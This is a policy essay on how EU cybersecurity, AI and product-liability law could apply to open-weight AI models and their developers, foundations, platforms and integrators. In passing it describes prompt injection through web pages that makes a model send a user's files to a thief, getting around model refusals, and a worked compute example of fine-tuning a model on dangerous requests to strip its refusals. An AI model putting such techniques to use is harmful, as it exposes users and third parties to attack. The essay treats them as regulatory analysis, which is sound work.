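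Fines might also discourage companies from publishing models at all. If a model is safe, that would be a serious loss for researchers and small businesses. But if it would give attackers a substantial new capability, the threat of a fine may prevent a release that should not happen. Lawmakers had no comparable reason to want foundations to stop maintaining free software.

### A foundation that maintains a family of models

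A foundation could come much closer to the CRA's idea of a steward if it accepted improvements from companies and universities, published a new version of a model every few months and kept a public list of known faults. It would support specific models over a long period, and companies would build those models into their products.

For flaws in the model, a steward's duties would work largely as they do for software. Suppose a researcher finds that the model obeys instructions hidden in web pages. The researcher writes to the contact address, the foundation passes the report to its developers, and they train a version that resists the attack. Companies that use the model have good reason to switch to the new version. If the foundation is funded by donations, exempting it from fines is also easy to defend.

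A new version could also be better at attacking other people's systems. To decide when to refuse to publish, the foundation would need a rule about which capabilities are too dangerous and people able to test for them, because a procedure for handling flaws would not cover that decision. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could run the tests for a foundation that cannot pay for them.

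Even a foundation with such a rule might not be able to stop a contributor who already has the new version's weights from publishing them after the foundation has refused. Open-source developers often start a rival version of a project when they disagree with its leaders. This protects users of ordinary software from bad management, but here it would defeat the precaution. The foundation would need to limit who can obtain unreleased weights, which conflicts with the open way such projects usually work.

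The argument against fines is weaker for a foundation whose models approach a dangerous threshold, because the foundation's lack of money does not make its releases less harmful. The law could instead let an authority delay publication until someone has tested the model. That would protect the public without taking money from the project, but it would go well beyond the CRA's steward regime.

### A platform that hosts other people's models

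Hugging Face neither trains most of the models on its platform nor keeps them viable, so under the CRA's approach it would probably not be their steward. Treating it as the steward of every model would also be unrealistic, because its staff could not test each upload for dangerous capabilities, and many uploads are small variations on existing models.

But a platform can do some things that the original developer cannot, such as stopping downloads of a modified version that someone else published and warning people on the page where they get the files. It may also be the first to notice that many people are downloading a version with its safeguards removed. Lawmakers could require a large platform to publish a policy on dangerous models, name a contact point and respond when an authority identifies a particular file. The platform would not have to examine everything in advance.

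Record-keeping needs more care, because download logs could help investigators after an attack but would also show which hospitals, journalists or researchers use which models. A record of when the platform received a warning and how it responded would be less intrusive, and would still let an authority check the platform's conduct.

The CRA's rule on incidents affecting a steward's servers would suit hosting platforms well. In July 2026, intruders broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. If they had replaced popular models with altered copies, many users might have unknowingly installed models with hidden harmful behaviour. Quick reporting would let users check their files. It would help less against misuse, because anyone who already has a dangerous model can share it through another site, and removing it from the main platform would only slow its spread.

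### Whether to extend the role beyond the CRA

inno3 has proposed extending the concept of the steward beyond the CRA. It also wants a "compliance passport" that would work across several EU laws, and legal recognition that companies contributing to shared digital resources differ from commercial publishers. It does not set out what duties a steward would have under the AI Act or the Product Liability Directive, or whether the freedom from fines would apply there too.

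The main argument for the proposal is that the three laws don't match. A foundation that publishes both software and models may be a steward under the CRA and still have to work out its position under the other two laws, neither of which uses the term. A shared status would reduce legal costs and give authorities a known contact for collaborative projects. inno3 also fears that companies will use free software without helping to maintain it if contributing brings duties and no legal benefit. Similarly, businesses that fine-tune a model could keep their improvements private if they found that safer than returning them to the project.

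This argument is weaker for a company that trains and publishes its own frontier model, because such a company often has commercial reasons to publish. If steward status replaced the company's duties under the AI Act, which the Commission can enforce with fines, the change would relax the rules for the releases with the most serious risks.

There is little evidence yet that stewardship works even for software. The duties do not apply until December 2027, and the Commission's first evaluation of the CRA is due by December 2030. Waiting that long would be a poor plan for AI, since open models have recently gained dangerous capabilities within months. But the lack of evidence is a reason to start with foundations that maintain models, whose work most resembles what the CRA's drafters had in mind, and to keep the duties and fines for frontier developers separate.

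Even this narrower extension would need a way to stop companies from avoiding their duties. A company could train a frontier model, give it to a foundation it funds and let the foundation publish the weights. If a law on AI stewards disregarded who paid for development, as recital 18 does, the company could benefit from the release while the foundation took on the light duties and nobody faced a fine. The law would have to give the company that trained the model its own duties, whoever publishes the weights.

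## Duties on companies that build on free components

The CRA imposes no duties on volunteers and only light ones on foundations, so companies that build free components into their products must do most of the work. For example, a company that makes an internet-connected thermostat with forty free libraries inside must make the whole thermostat secure and deal with vulnerabilities in every library throughout the support period, even though it wrote none of them.

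The Commission's July 2026 guidance limits these duties. According to Orrick, a manufacturer that builds free components into its product does not become responsible for each component's own compliance with the CRA. The thermostat maker has to show that the thermostat is secure with all forty libraries in it, but does not have to put each library through its own conformity assessment.

### Checking components before use

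Article 13(5) of the European Union's regulation requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, so that these do not compromise the product's security. It expressly covers free components that nobody has placed on the market. The preamble lists four possible checks. A manufacturer can look for a CE mark on the component, review its history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run extra security tests. How much it should do depends on the risk the component poses.

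The first check is useless for most free components, because a noncommercial project has no conformity assessment and a steward is not allowed to use the CE mark. The thermostat maker would rely on the other three. For a library that formats dates, the maker might only search a database, but it should test the library that receives commands from the internet much more thoroughly.

This flexibility makes the duty manageable for a company with hundreds of components but also makes it hard to know when the company has done enough. The simplest checks find only what is already public. In November 2021, a month before Log4Shell became known, a current version of Log4j would probably have passed both the database search and the review of updates. Due diligence at the design stage helps a company avoid abandoned or notoriously insecure components, but it offers little protection against a flaw that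 nobody has found yet.

### Reporting flaws and sharing fixes

Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and to deal with it in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the code or documentation with the maintainer. Otherwise, a company could repair its own copy without telling the maintainer and leave other users exposed.

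Information about flaws in free software often spreads slowly. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerability Propagation Across Open Source Software Ecosystems*, followed 84,520 vulnerabilities through 28 collections of software, such as PyPI and Debian. Among vulnerabilities that appeared in more than one collection, the median time between the first and last appearance was about two years, and records of more serious flaws did not spread any faster. These delays suggest that a company cannot count on hearing about a flaw just because someone else has recorded it, although they do not show how long products stayed unrepaired.

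The duty has limits. A manufacturer that removes a faulty component, or waits for the maintainer to repair it, has no fix to share. A manufacturer that writes a fix does not have to adapt it to later versions of the project or help maintain it, and the maintainer can reject it. If the project has been abandoned, there may be nobody to receive the report.

Maintainers also need time to read vulnerability reports. In *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, a report for the Linux Foundation, Lawson (2026) found that the number of published vulnerabilities in more than 12,000 open-source projects was 394% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Lawson suggests better automated scanning, AI tools and audits prompted by the CRA as possible causes. A report that comes with a tested fix saves a maintainer work, but maintainers would have far more work if a thousand companies forwarded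 output from the same scanner.

### The software bill of materials

A company can act on news of a flawed component only if it knows which of its products contain that component. The CRA therefore requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The Commission may specify the format.

The list has to cover only "top-level" components, meaning those the manufacturer chose itself. Suppose the thermostat maker uses a free web server that uses Log4j. An SBOM that meets the minimum would name the web server but could leave out Log4j, so it would not help the company find a flaw like Log4Shell. A careful manufacturer would list the deeper layers anyway.

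The manufacturer must keep the software bill of materials (SBOM) in its technical documentation and give it to an authority on request, but need not publish it. National authorities can also collect SBOMs for a category of products to find out how heavily the EU depends on particular components, but they may share the results only in anonymous, aggregated form. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and avoids giving attackers a list of targets. It also means that a developer whose library is in ten thousand thermostats cannot learn this from an SBOM and ask the manufacturer for support.

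Companies have begun to prepare. In a survey that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ran at the end of 2025, 78% of respondents had started to introduce SBOMs and 44% were in a pilot or limited phase, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries*. Lawson asked a stricter question and found that only 32% of manufacturers produced SBOMs for all their products.

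### Voluntary attestations

If a thousand companies use the same library, all of them have to check it, and many may send its maintainer the same questions. Article 25 of the CRA lets the Commission avoid this duplication by setting up voluntary programmes. In these programmes, someone assesses a free component against some or all of the CRA's requirements and issues an attestation that every manufacturer can use. Developers, manufacturers, users and public administrations can all start or pay for an assessment. The idea resembles the industry groups that Bert Hubert proposed in 2023.

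*ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) compares duplicate compliance requests to a "denial-of-service attack" on maintainers. The Eclipse Foundation's Open Regulatory Compliance (ORC) group wants attestations to give manufacturers a structured way to pay the projects they rely on. Basic attestations would be free, and projects could choose a higher level if they had the capacity.

Neag warns in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* that some forms of self-attestation could undermine the balance that Article 25 was meant to strike. This could happen if large customers come to expect maintainers to vouch for their own code, because a volunteer who declines may then lose users to a project that agrees. Some of the manufacturer's work would then move back to volunteers, even though the programme would be voluntary in law.

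Manufacturers cannot use the scheme yet, because the Commission must first create it through a delegated act (secondary legislation that fills in details). Slides from the 2026 open-source conference FOSDEM mention a study on attestations. According to Giacomoni, the details of a possible act were not yet available in April 2026. As of August, the European Union's implementation timeline listed no such act between then and December 2027. Open-source groups are building tools in the meantime. In October, OpenSSF (2026) presented its Gemara project as a way to simplify attestations and help companies with due diligence.

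### Who pays the maintainers

One criticism of the CRA is that it creates no fund for maintaining free software and does not require manufacturers to give money or help to the projects they use. A manufacturer can meet its duties by patching its own copy of a component, switching to another component, buying a supported version from a company such as Red Hat, or running a scanner and filing the results. A company that fears liability for a component has more reason to cut back on using it than to invest in it. The steward regime does not change this, because a manufacturer gains no legal advantage by choosing a component that has a steward.

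Lawson replies that companies will contribute because the alternatives cost more, and expects that the CRA may make contributing "the only financially rational path forward". Many companies keep private forks, or modified copies of open-source components. Each time the original changes, the company has to carry its modifications over to the new version. Lawson cites a 2025 survey of 236 respondents in which organisations had an average of 86 private forks, each requiring 60 hours of work per release. At $50 an hour, that comes to $258,000 per release. If the original project accepts a company's fix, the company no longer has to maintain that fix separately.

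The figures support this for large companies, which spent about 11,150 hours per release on their forks. Companies with fewer than 250 employees spent about 147 hours, or $7,350, which many would pay to avoid negotiating with a project's maintainers. Some companies also keep forks because they want features that the maintainers do not, and they would still need those forks if they shared their security fixes. The Linux Foundation has an interest in the argument because it hosts many projects that would benefit from contributions.

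Lawson also analysed 12,863 projects and found that those with contributors from more organisations tended to have better security. Contributing may improve security, but companies may also prefer to contribute to projects that are already well run.

The survey reached 843 people in early 2026 through the Linux Foundation's subscribers, partner communities and social media, and between 194 and 219 of them answered the questions for manufacturers. Of the manufacturers, 51% passively relied on projects to supply security fixes, and another 23% patched components internally. When asked whether they would contribute fixes in future, 39% did not know and 20% had decided against it. Once Article 13(6) applies, the companies that had decided against it will have to share any fix they write for a component in their products.

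General readiness was low as well. Only 34% of manufacturers regularly assessed the security of their open-source components, and 41% expected to comply fully with the CRA by December 2027. Two thirds of all respondents knew little or nothing about the law, a slightly higher share than a year before. The sample probably overstates readiness in the wider industry, because it came largely from people already involved in open source. Smaller companies have the most to do, since 62% of them built more than three quarters of their products on open-source software, compared with 35% of larger organisations.

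On this evidence, the CRA will probably lead to more shared fixes, mostly from large companies, but it gives maintainers no dependable income. The lack of income matters less for frontier AI, where the developer of a free model is usually richer than the companies that build on it. It would matter for a foundation that maintains a family of open models, because the foundation could end up answering questions from hundreds of manufacturers unpaid.

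### Who is responsible after a change

Under Articles 21 and 22 of the CRA, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product and supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties. A change is substantial if it alters the product's intended purpose in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, or if it increases the cybersecurity risk. A security fix that does not change the purpose does not count, and a new set of icons usually does not either. Adding a new way to enter data may well count, because it gives attackers another way in.

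The modifier's duties cover only the part it changed, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. Orrick adds that the modifier does not have to repeat tests on the parts it left alone. If a company instead assembles components into a new product, it is the manufacturer of that product from the start. A business that fine-tunes a free model and sells an app built on it is usually in this position.

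The AI Act has a different test for people who modify general-purpose AI models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the threshold only has to document its own changes.

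The CRA's test depends on what a change does, not on how much computing it took, as in the AI Act. A computing threshold is easy to apply and spares the many businesses that adapt a model to their own work, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

### A worked example

Consider an imaginary open-weight model that uses 200 billion parameters to process each token (a short piece of text). Its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power needed for training at six operations per parameter per token:

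6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This amount of compute is just above the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. One third of this amount is 4 × 10^24 operations.

Someone then fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples of dangerous requests with helpful answers. Each example has 1,000 tokens and the model goes through the set three times, which makes 30 million tokens:

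6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^7) = 3.6 × 10^19 operations

The table also includes a much more ambitious project, in which a skilled team trains the model on 10 billion tokens of specialist material about attacking software.

| Training run | Tokens | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 100% |
| AI Act threshold for modifiers | About 3.3 trillion | 4 × 10^24 | 33% |
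| Specialist training on software attacks | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| Small fine-tune to remove refusals | 30 million | 3.6 × 10^19 | 0.0003% |

The experiments on refusal training suggest that the small run could remove most of the model's refusals while using only about 1/110,000 of the computing power set by the threshold. The specialist project would use less than 1/300. Some methods need more computing power than this formula estimates, because the model has to generate many practice attempts as it learns. Even so, a modifier would need resources close to those of the original developer to reach the threshold.

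The two modifiers in the example would therefore not become providers of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. They could have duties under the CRA only if they supplied the modified model commercially. Even then, a regulator would have to decide whether a model that answers more dangerous questions poses a greater cybersecurity risk if it is no easier to break into.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a test that considers both the computing power used to change a model and whether the change creates or increases a risk. Under such a test, removing a model's refusals could count as a substantial change even if it took little computing. But a hospital adapting a model to its own records would also have to assess the consequences before it knew whether it had any duties. Hacker and Holweg suggest simplified compliance for smaller companies, which would reduce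 that burden.

### Companies that put an open model in a product

The CRA's rules for manufacturers suit a company that sells a product built on an open-weight model. Suppose a firm fine-tunes such a model to read patients' messages and suggest which ones a doctor should answer first. The firm knows what the product is for, chooses the safeguards around the model and has contracts with the clinics that use the product. It also has a strong reason to be careful, because it may have to compensate people the product injures.

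The firm cannot do its due diligence alone, however, because it can learn so little from the weights. It needs to know what data the developer used, how the developer tested the model, which languages and tasks the model handles badly, and whether the developer still corrects faults. If the product counts as a high-risk AI system, the firm's risk assessment under the CRA must also consider AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. The firm can hardly assess that risk without information from the developer. Yet Article 13(5) places duties only on the firm and does not oblige the developer of a free model to answer its questions.

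Hacker and Holweg would have the developer test the original model in general conditions and publish the results. The firm would test its modified version in the setting where doctors will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the original, investigators can later run both versions to see which produces a harmful answer.

This comparison works well when the firm's own training has introduced a fault, but it can mislead when the problem is a dangerous capability. An original model with intact refusals would decline to help with an attack, while the fine-tuned version might comply. The fine-tuner would then appear responsible, although the original developer had supplied the capability. To find such a capability, the developer has to test a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it.

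An SBOM for AI products would be fairly easy to introduce. It could name the model, its exact version, any further training and the main datasets. If a researcher found hidden harmful behaviour in a popular model, manufacturers could quickly identify the affected products. The list would have to go deeper than the CRA's minimum, because a firm may start from a model that a third party fine-tuned from another model, and the fault could lie in either.

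Fixes to open-weight models would be harder to share than fixes to software. A software fix is often a few lines that a maintainer can read and add to the project. A fix made by fine-tuning is a new set of weights, which the developer cannot read or easily combine with fixes from other companies. If the firm trained on patients' messages, sharing the new weights may also reveal private information. The firm could still share a description of the fault and the tests that expose it, which may be more useful to the developer than the weights.

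Attestations could work well for flaws in open models, because anyone with the weights can test for them and Article 25 of the CRA lets outsiders start an assessment. A group of hospitals could pay a laboratory to examine a model once and share the result. The attestation would hold only for the exact version tested, and it would cover the CRA's security requirements, which do not limit what a model can help a user do to other people.

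### Users who sell nothing

These duties do not affect someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital, because the attacker is not selling anything, will not draw up an SBOM and does not care whether the model is well documented.

A person who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result for free would usually fall outside the CRA and below the AI Act's threshold for modifiers. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because anyone who wanted to help criminals could publish anonymously. It would also impose duties on thousands of businesses and researchers who fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

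Honest customers are unlikely to press developers to test for dangerous capabilities either. A firm that sells software to clinics has good reason to insist on evidence that a model is accurate and resists tampering, but little reason to ask whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the answer would not affect the firm's product. Developers who want businesses to adopt their models may therefore document them better without ever testing them for the capabilities that matter most to attackers.

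## Reporting vulnerabilities and issuing updates

A manufacturer's duties under the CRA continue after it has sold a product. It must report attacks on the product to the authorities, supply security updates for years, and withdraw or recall the product if it cannot bring it into compliance. The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, fifteen months before the other two. All three duties depend on the manufacturer being able to find out what is happening to its product and do something about it, and a developer that has published a model's weights is much less able to do either.

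### What manufacturers must report

The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if an attacker is reliably known to have used it against a system without the owner's permission. A severe incident could be a break-in that lets an attacker put malicious code into the manufacturer's updates. Manufacturers do not have to report flaws that nobody has exploited, or flaws that researchers find while testing in good faith.

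| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available | Within one month of the notification |

In its early warning about an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer has to state little more than that the attack has happened and in which member states it knows the product is available. It must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it takes too long, the national authorities can tell them instead.

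The reporting duty covers products that were on sale before it began. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it also continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, so a company may have to report an attack on an old router that it no longer repairs.

The Commission's guidance limits when manufacturers must report flaws in components. For example, a thermostat maker that uses a free library with an exploited flaw has to notify the authorities only if attackers have exploited the flaw in its thermostats. It must still deal with the flaw and tell the library's maintainer, unless it can confirm that the maintainer already knows. This exception should spare maintainers some of the duplicate reports they fear.

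A manufacturer that fails to report can face the CRA's highest fines, although authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. These fines may not be available until December 2027, because Article 71 makes the reporting article apply early but not the article on fines.

Stewards have no reporting duties until 11 December 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Their reporting duties will then depend on whether they help develop the software or only run its servers. Article 24 will also require them to warn users about severe incidents on those servers, but its wording does not extend this duty to exploited flaws in the software.

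### ENISA's platform and its first months

ENISA runs the Single Reporting Platform, a website for these reports. A manufacturer addresses each report to the computer security incident response team of one member state, normally the country where it makes most decisions about its products' security. ENISA usually receives the report at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and gives the market surveillance authorities the information they need to enforce the law.

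A company with no main establishment in the EU reports in the EU country where its authorised representative, importer or distributor is based or, if it has none of these, where it has the most users. Counting users would be awkward for a foreign developer of open weights, since people can download a model anonymously and pass on copies, but the law lets the company rely on whatever information it has.

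The platform opened on time, but ENISA published its address only the day before, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that companies have to type in each notification by hand because their software cannot submit reports automatically. Daniel Thompson, who runs the software company Crab Nebula, described a thirty-field web form in *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (2026), a podcast interview with the security specialist Josh Bressers.

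In October the platform was still available only in English, and its 72-hour counter was wrong. The counter allowed 48 hours from the early warning, so a company that sent its warning two hours after discovering an attack would see its notification marked overdue 50 hours after the discovery. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page records an upgrade on 4 November. The platform also did not accept voluntary reports, which ENISA had earlier said would be possible after the launch, so researchers and other outsiders had to contact a national team directly.

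It is too early to judge whether reports submitted through ENISA's reporting platform lead to faster fixes or fewer attacks. ENISA's pages about the platform do not give the number of reports received, and the agency's first report on trends is due by September 2028. The Commission must assess the platform's effectiveness by the same month.

### Why experts feared early disclosure

While lawmakers were negotiating the CRA, dozens of security experts signed the *Joint Letter of Experts on CRA and Vulnerability Disclosure* (October 2023), which objected to the 24-hour reporting deadline. Manufacturers can seldom fix a flaw in a day, so many reports would concern flaws that attackers could still exploit. The signatories feared that government agencies would accumulate a list of these flaws, which criminals or foreign spies could steal and the governments' own intelligence services might exploit.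 They also worried that the deadline could harm cooperation between companies and researchers, who normally keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready. They suggested that companies report within 72 hours of a fix becoming available.

The final law kept the 24-hour deadline, with some safeguards. A national team can delay passing on a report, for example if the manufacturer expects to have a fix shortly. The European Commission specified the conditions for such delays in December 2025. In rarer cases, such as when attackers have exploited the flaw in only one member state, ENISA at first receives only an outline. The manufacturer can describe the flaw in general terms, without explaining how to reproduce the attack. The signatories had also wanted the law to forbid intelligence services to use the information, but the CRA's articles on reporting do not expressly do so.

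Bressers is more worried about secrecy. In the podcast, Thompson said that a company sometimes has good reason to stay quiet until it has dealt with an attack. Bressers objected that a company should tell users about a flaw once attackers are exploiting it, because even before the company has a fix, it can explain how to recognise an attack or work around the problem.

The letter mainly objected to governments collecting details of unfixed flaws, whereas Bressers mainly objects to leaving users uninformed. Authorities could partly address both concerns by collecting few technical details and making sure that users hear about flaws quickly.

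With AI, publishing a fix can now endanger people who have not installed it, since GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. This makes it more important to distribute updates quickly, and it is another reason to keep technical details out of early reports.

### What would count as exploiting a model

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. If a model's weights count as a product under the CRA and their developer counts as a manufacturer, neither of which is certain, a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a web page would easily fit this definition, and a refusal that users can get around might too. But the developer would have to report a flaw only if someone had exploited it in a system without the owner's permission.

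| Event | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a web page make the model send a user's files to a thief | Yes, once there is reliable evidence |
| Someone gets around the model's refusals on their own computer | No, because the owner of the system has agreed |
| Someone gets around the refusals of a clinic's chatbot and reads patients' records | Probably, if the weakness is in the model; the chatbot's manufacturer would have to report it too |
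| An attacker uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and breaks in | Probably not; the manufacturer of the hospital's software would have to report the flaw |
| An intruder replaces the weights on the developer's download server | Yes, as a severe incident |

The CRA would not cover most misuse of a dangerous capability. An attacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's systems has permission to use their own computer, and the flaw they exploit is in the hospital's software.

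A regulator could read the definition more broadly and treat a weak refusal as a flaw that led to the break-in, because under the preamble an exploited vulnerability can involve a breach that affects people other than the product's users. But the definition requires exploitation without the owner's permission, and the refusal failed on the attacker's own machine. The argument also fails if the attacker removed the refusals by fine-tuning, or if the model never had any.

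The deadline for the final report would also cause trouble, because it runs from the day a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available. If the problem is a dangerous ability in copies that the developer cannot change, there may never be one, and the case could stay open indefinitely. A reporting duty for open models would need a fixed deadline for the final report, whether or not anyone had found a remedy.

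### How a developer would learn of misuse

The CRA's deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of an attack. The provider of a hosted model can look for suspicious requests in its own records. An open-weight developer has no records of what people do on private machines, so it has to hear about misuse from the police, victims, security companies or journalists. These sources may not know which model the attacker used, especially if someone had modified and renamed it. The developer might therefore never become aware of an attack, in which case a 24-hour rule would never require it to send a report.

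The AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents fits misuse better. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, including open-weight models, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An attack that uses a model to shut down a hospital could qualify even if the model has no flaw.

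The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps providers comply with the Act, sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. A provider has two days if its model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines are longer than the CRA's, which is reasonable because establishing that a model contributed to a death usually takes longer than establishing that attackers have exploited a flaw.

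The Code also suggests that companies look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and give downstream businesses and users a way to contact them. An open-weight developer can do all of this cheaply, but it will find only incidents that somebody else has already connected to the model. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early October 2026, so a developer that relied on public sources would have had nothing to report, even if attackers were using the model.

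Incident reports also come late, because somebody must have suffered harm first. Suppose researchers discover, before any serious incident, that a little extra training makes a published model much better at planning attacks on power stations. A warning then would be more useful to the power companies than one after an attack. A law on open models should therefore require developers to report important new findings about a released model's capabilities, as well as incidents.

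### Updates and the support period

The CRA requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities during a support period, which must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is usually five years, but the maker of an industrial controller that normally lasts fifteen years should plan for much more. Security updates are normally free, and each must remain available for at least ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later. The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year in which support will end.

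The manufacturer must also keep testing the product during this time. According to Orrick, it must regularly consider whether new threats require different tests, not just repeat the same ones. This rule would be useful for AI because methods of getting dangerous help from a model improve after its release. A developer that retested an old model could discover risks it had missed and warn people, even though it could not change the copies already in use.

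Under Article 13(10), a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software only has to fix the latest one, as long as users can switch to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. This suits AI developers, who often replace an old model instead of repairing it. If GLM-5.2 had a security flaw, Z.ai could direct users to GLM-5.3, provided that it ran on the same machines. A much larger model that needed more expensive chips would not meet the condition. A clinic that had fine-tuned the old model might also have to pay to repeat that work on the new one, which could count as a cost of adapting its software.

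When a flaw harms the model's own users, a new version can do much of what a software update does. The main difficulty is reaching those users, because a file of weights does not check for updates and the developer may not know who has it. A mailing list for businesses and a prominent notice on the download page would help.

Releasing a safer version of a model does very little to prevent misuse. When a company installs a software update, attackers have one fewer target. But if 9,999 of a model's 10,000 users switch to a safer version and the remaining user is a criminal, the danger is almost unchanged. The criminal may even benefit if the developer explains in detail which dangerous abilities the new version removes.

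The end of support also means something different for models. An end date helps buyers of ordinary software plan a replacement. The CRA's preamble also suggests that manufacturers consider releasing the source code at that point, to the public or to another company, so that someone can keep fixing it. For a closed frontier model, public release would mean publishing the weights, which the developer could never reverse. If the weights are already public, a dangerous capability remains dangerous until society has better defences against it, regardless of when the developer's support ends.

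### Withdrawal and recall

A national authority that has good reason to think a product poses a significant cybersecurity risk must evaluate it. If the product breaks the CRA's rules, the authority can order the manufacturer to correct it, withdraw it (stop further supply) or recall it (get it back from users). If the manufacturer does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the product in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. The Commission can also order measures for the whole EU in urgent cases if national authorities have not acted effectively.

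Article 57 lets authorities act even against products that comply with the CRA. It applies if a product poses a significant cybersecurity risk and threatens people's health or safety, essential services or some other public interest. A model that is very good at breaking into hospital computer systems might qualify, because a cybersecurity risk under the CRA need not involve an incident that affects the product itself. The drafters probably did not have AI models in mind, however.

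This reading is untested, and a developer could object that the CRA covers the security of products, not what people do with them. Article 57 would not cover a model that helps to create biological weapons, or any model supplied outside a commercial activity. Still, it is closer than most of the CRA to what a law on dangerous capabilities would need, because authorities can act without first finding a defect.

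An order to withdraw a model could keep its weights from many people if it came in the first hours after release, when few may have them. It would be much less effective for a popular model, which people may already have downloaded millions of times. Even then, removing the files from the main platforms would make the model harder to find, which might stop some unskilled users but not a determined attacker.

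Recalling an open-weight model is close to useless. A developer could ask everyone to delete their copies, but an attacker would ignore the request, and no authority could check who had complied. A hospital might comply if it had a good replacement, so a recall would mostly remove the model from the people least likely to misuse it.

### Disclosing flaws in models

Fixing a dangerous model, withdrawing it or ending support for it does not stop someone who wants to keep using their copy. The Cyber Resilience Act's arrangements for sharing information transfer better to open-weight models, because they help potential victims without needing the attacker's cooperation.

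Manufacturers must have a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately and the manufacturer has time to fix it before the details become public. The preamble encourages member states to protect researchers from prosecution and lawsuits, but does not oblige them to. Under Article 17, however, making a report does not in itself increase anyone's liability.

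Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They found that methods of reporting flaws in AI models lagged far behind those in software security. They recommended a standard report form, company programmes that cover many kinds of flaws and protect researchers who act in good faith, and a shared way to send reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because a trick that gets around one company's safeguards may also work on another company's model.

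Researchers who study open weights need somewhat different protection. They can test a model on their own computers, so they don't have to worry that its developer will close their accounts. But testing whether a model can write malicious software, for example, may create legal risks that a developer's promise cannot remove, and only governments can protect researchers from prosecution.

Deciding when to publish a finding is also harder for open-weight models. In software security, researchers normally keep a vulnerability secret until a fix is available. If they find a dangerous capability in a published model, no fix will reach the copies attackers have. Publishing the details could teach more people how to use the capability, while keeping quiet would leave potential victims unprepared. Researchers should be able to warn people who can strengthen defences, such as the makers of vulnerable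 software or companies that produce DNA to order, without making the details public.

ENISA's platform is a reasonable starting point for such a channel, because a single report can reach authorities in several countries and there are rules for delaying its circulation. Its first version does not accept voluntary reports from outsiders, but a channel for open models would have to, since researchers, security companies and integrators will often know about a problem before the developer does. The channel would also need a way to warn companies that have built products on the model. Their software bills of materials could show which products use it, if manufacturers listed the exact model and authorities could use the lists for this purpose.

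## The revised Product Liability Directive: who pays for harm

Reports and updates can limit harm, and the revised Product Liability Directive lets people who are still harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its maker. It covers products placed on the market, or first used commercially, after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software was a product.

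### What the Directive covers

Liability is strict, so even a careful company may have to pay. Software counts as a product however it is supplied, but the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software".

A developer that publishes only weights could argue that the weights are information too, since they do nothing until another program runs them. But the Directive covers software because, according to its preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". Weights largely determine what a model does when it runs, so a court could well disagree with the developer. This question matters less once a company has built the model into a product, because the Directive's definition of a component includes any intangible item.

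Only certain losses count:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property that the owner uses at least partly in private life | Yes |
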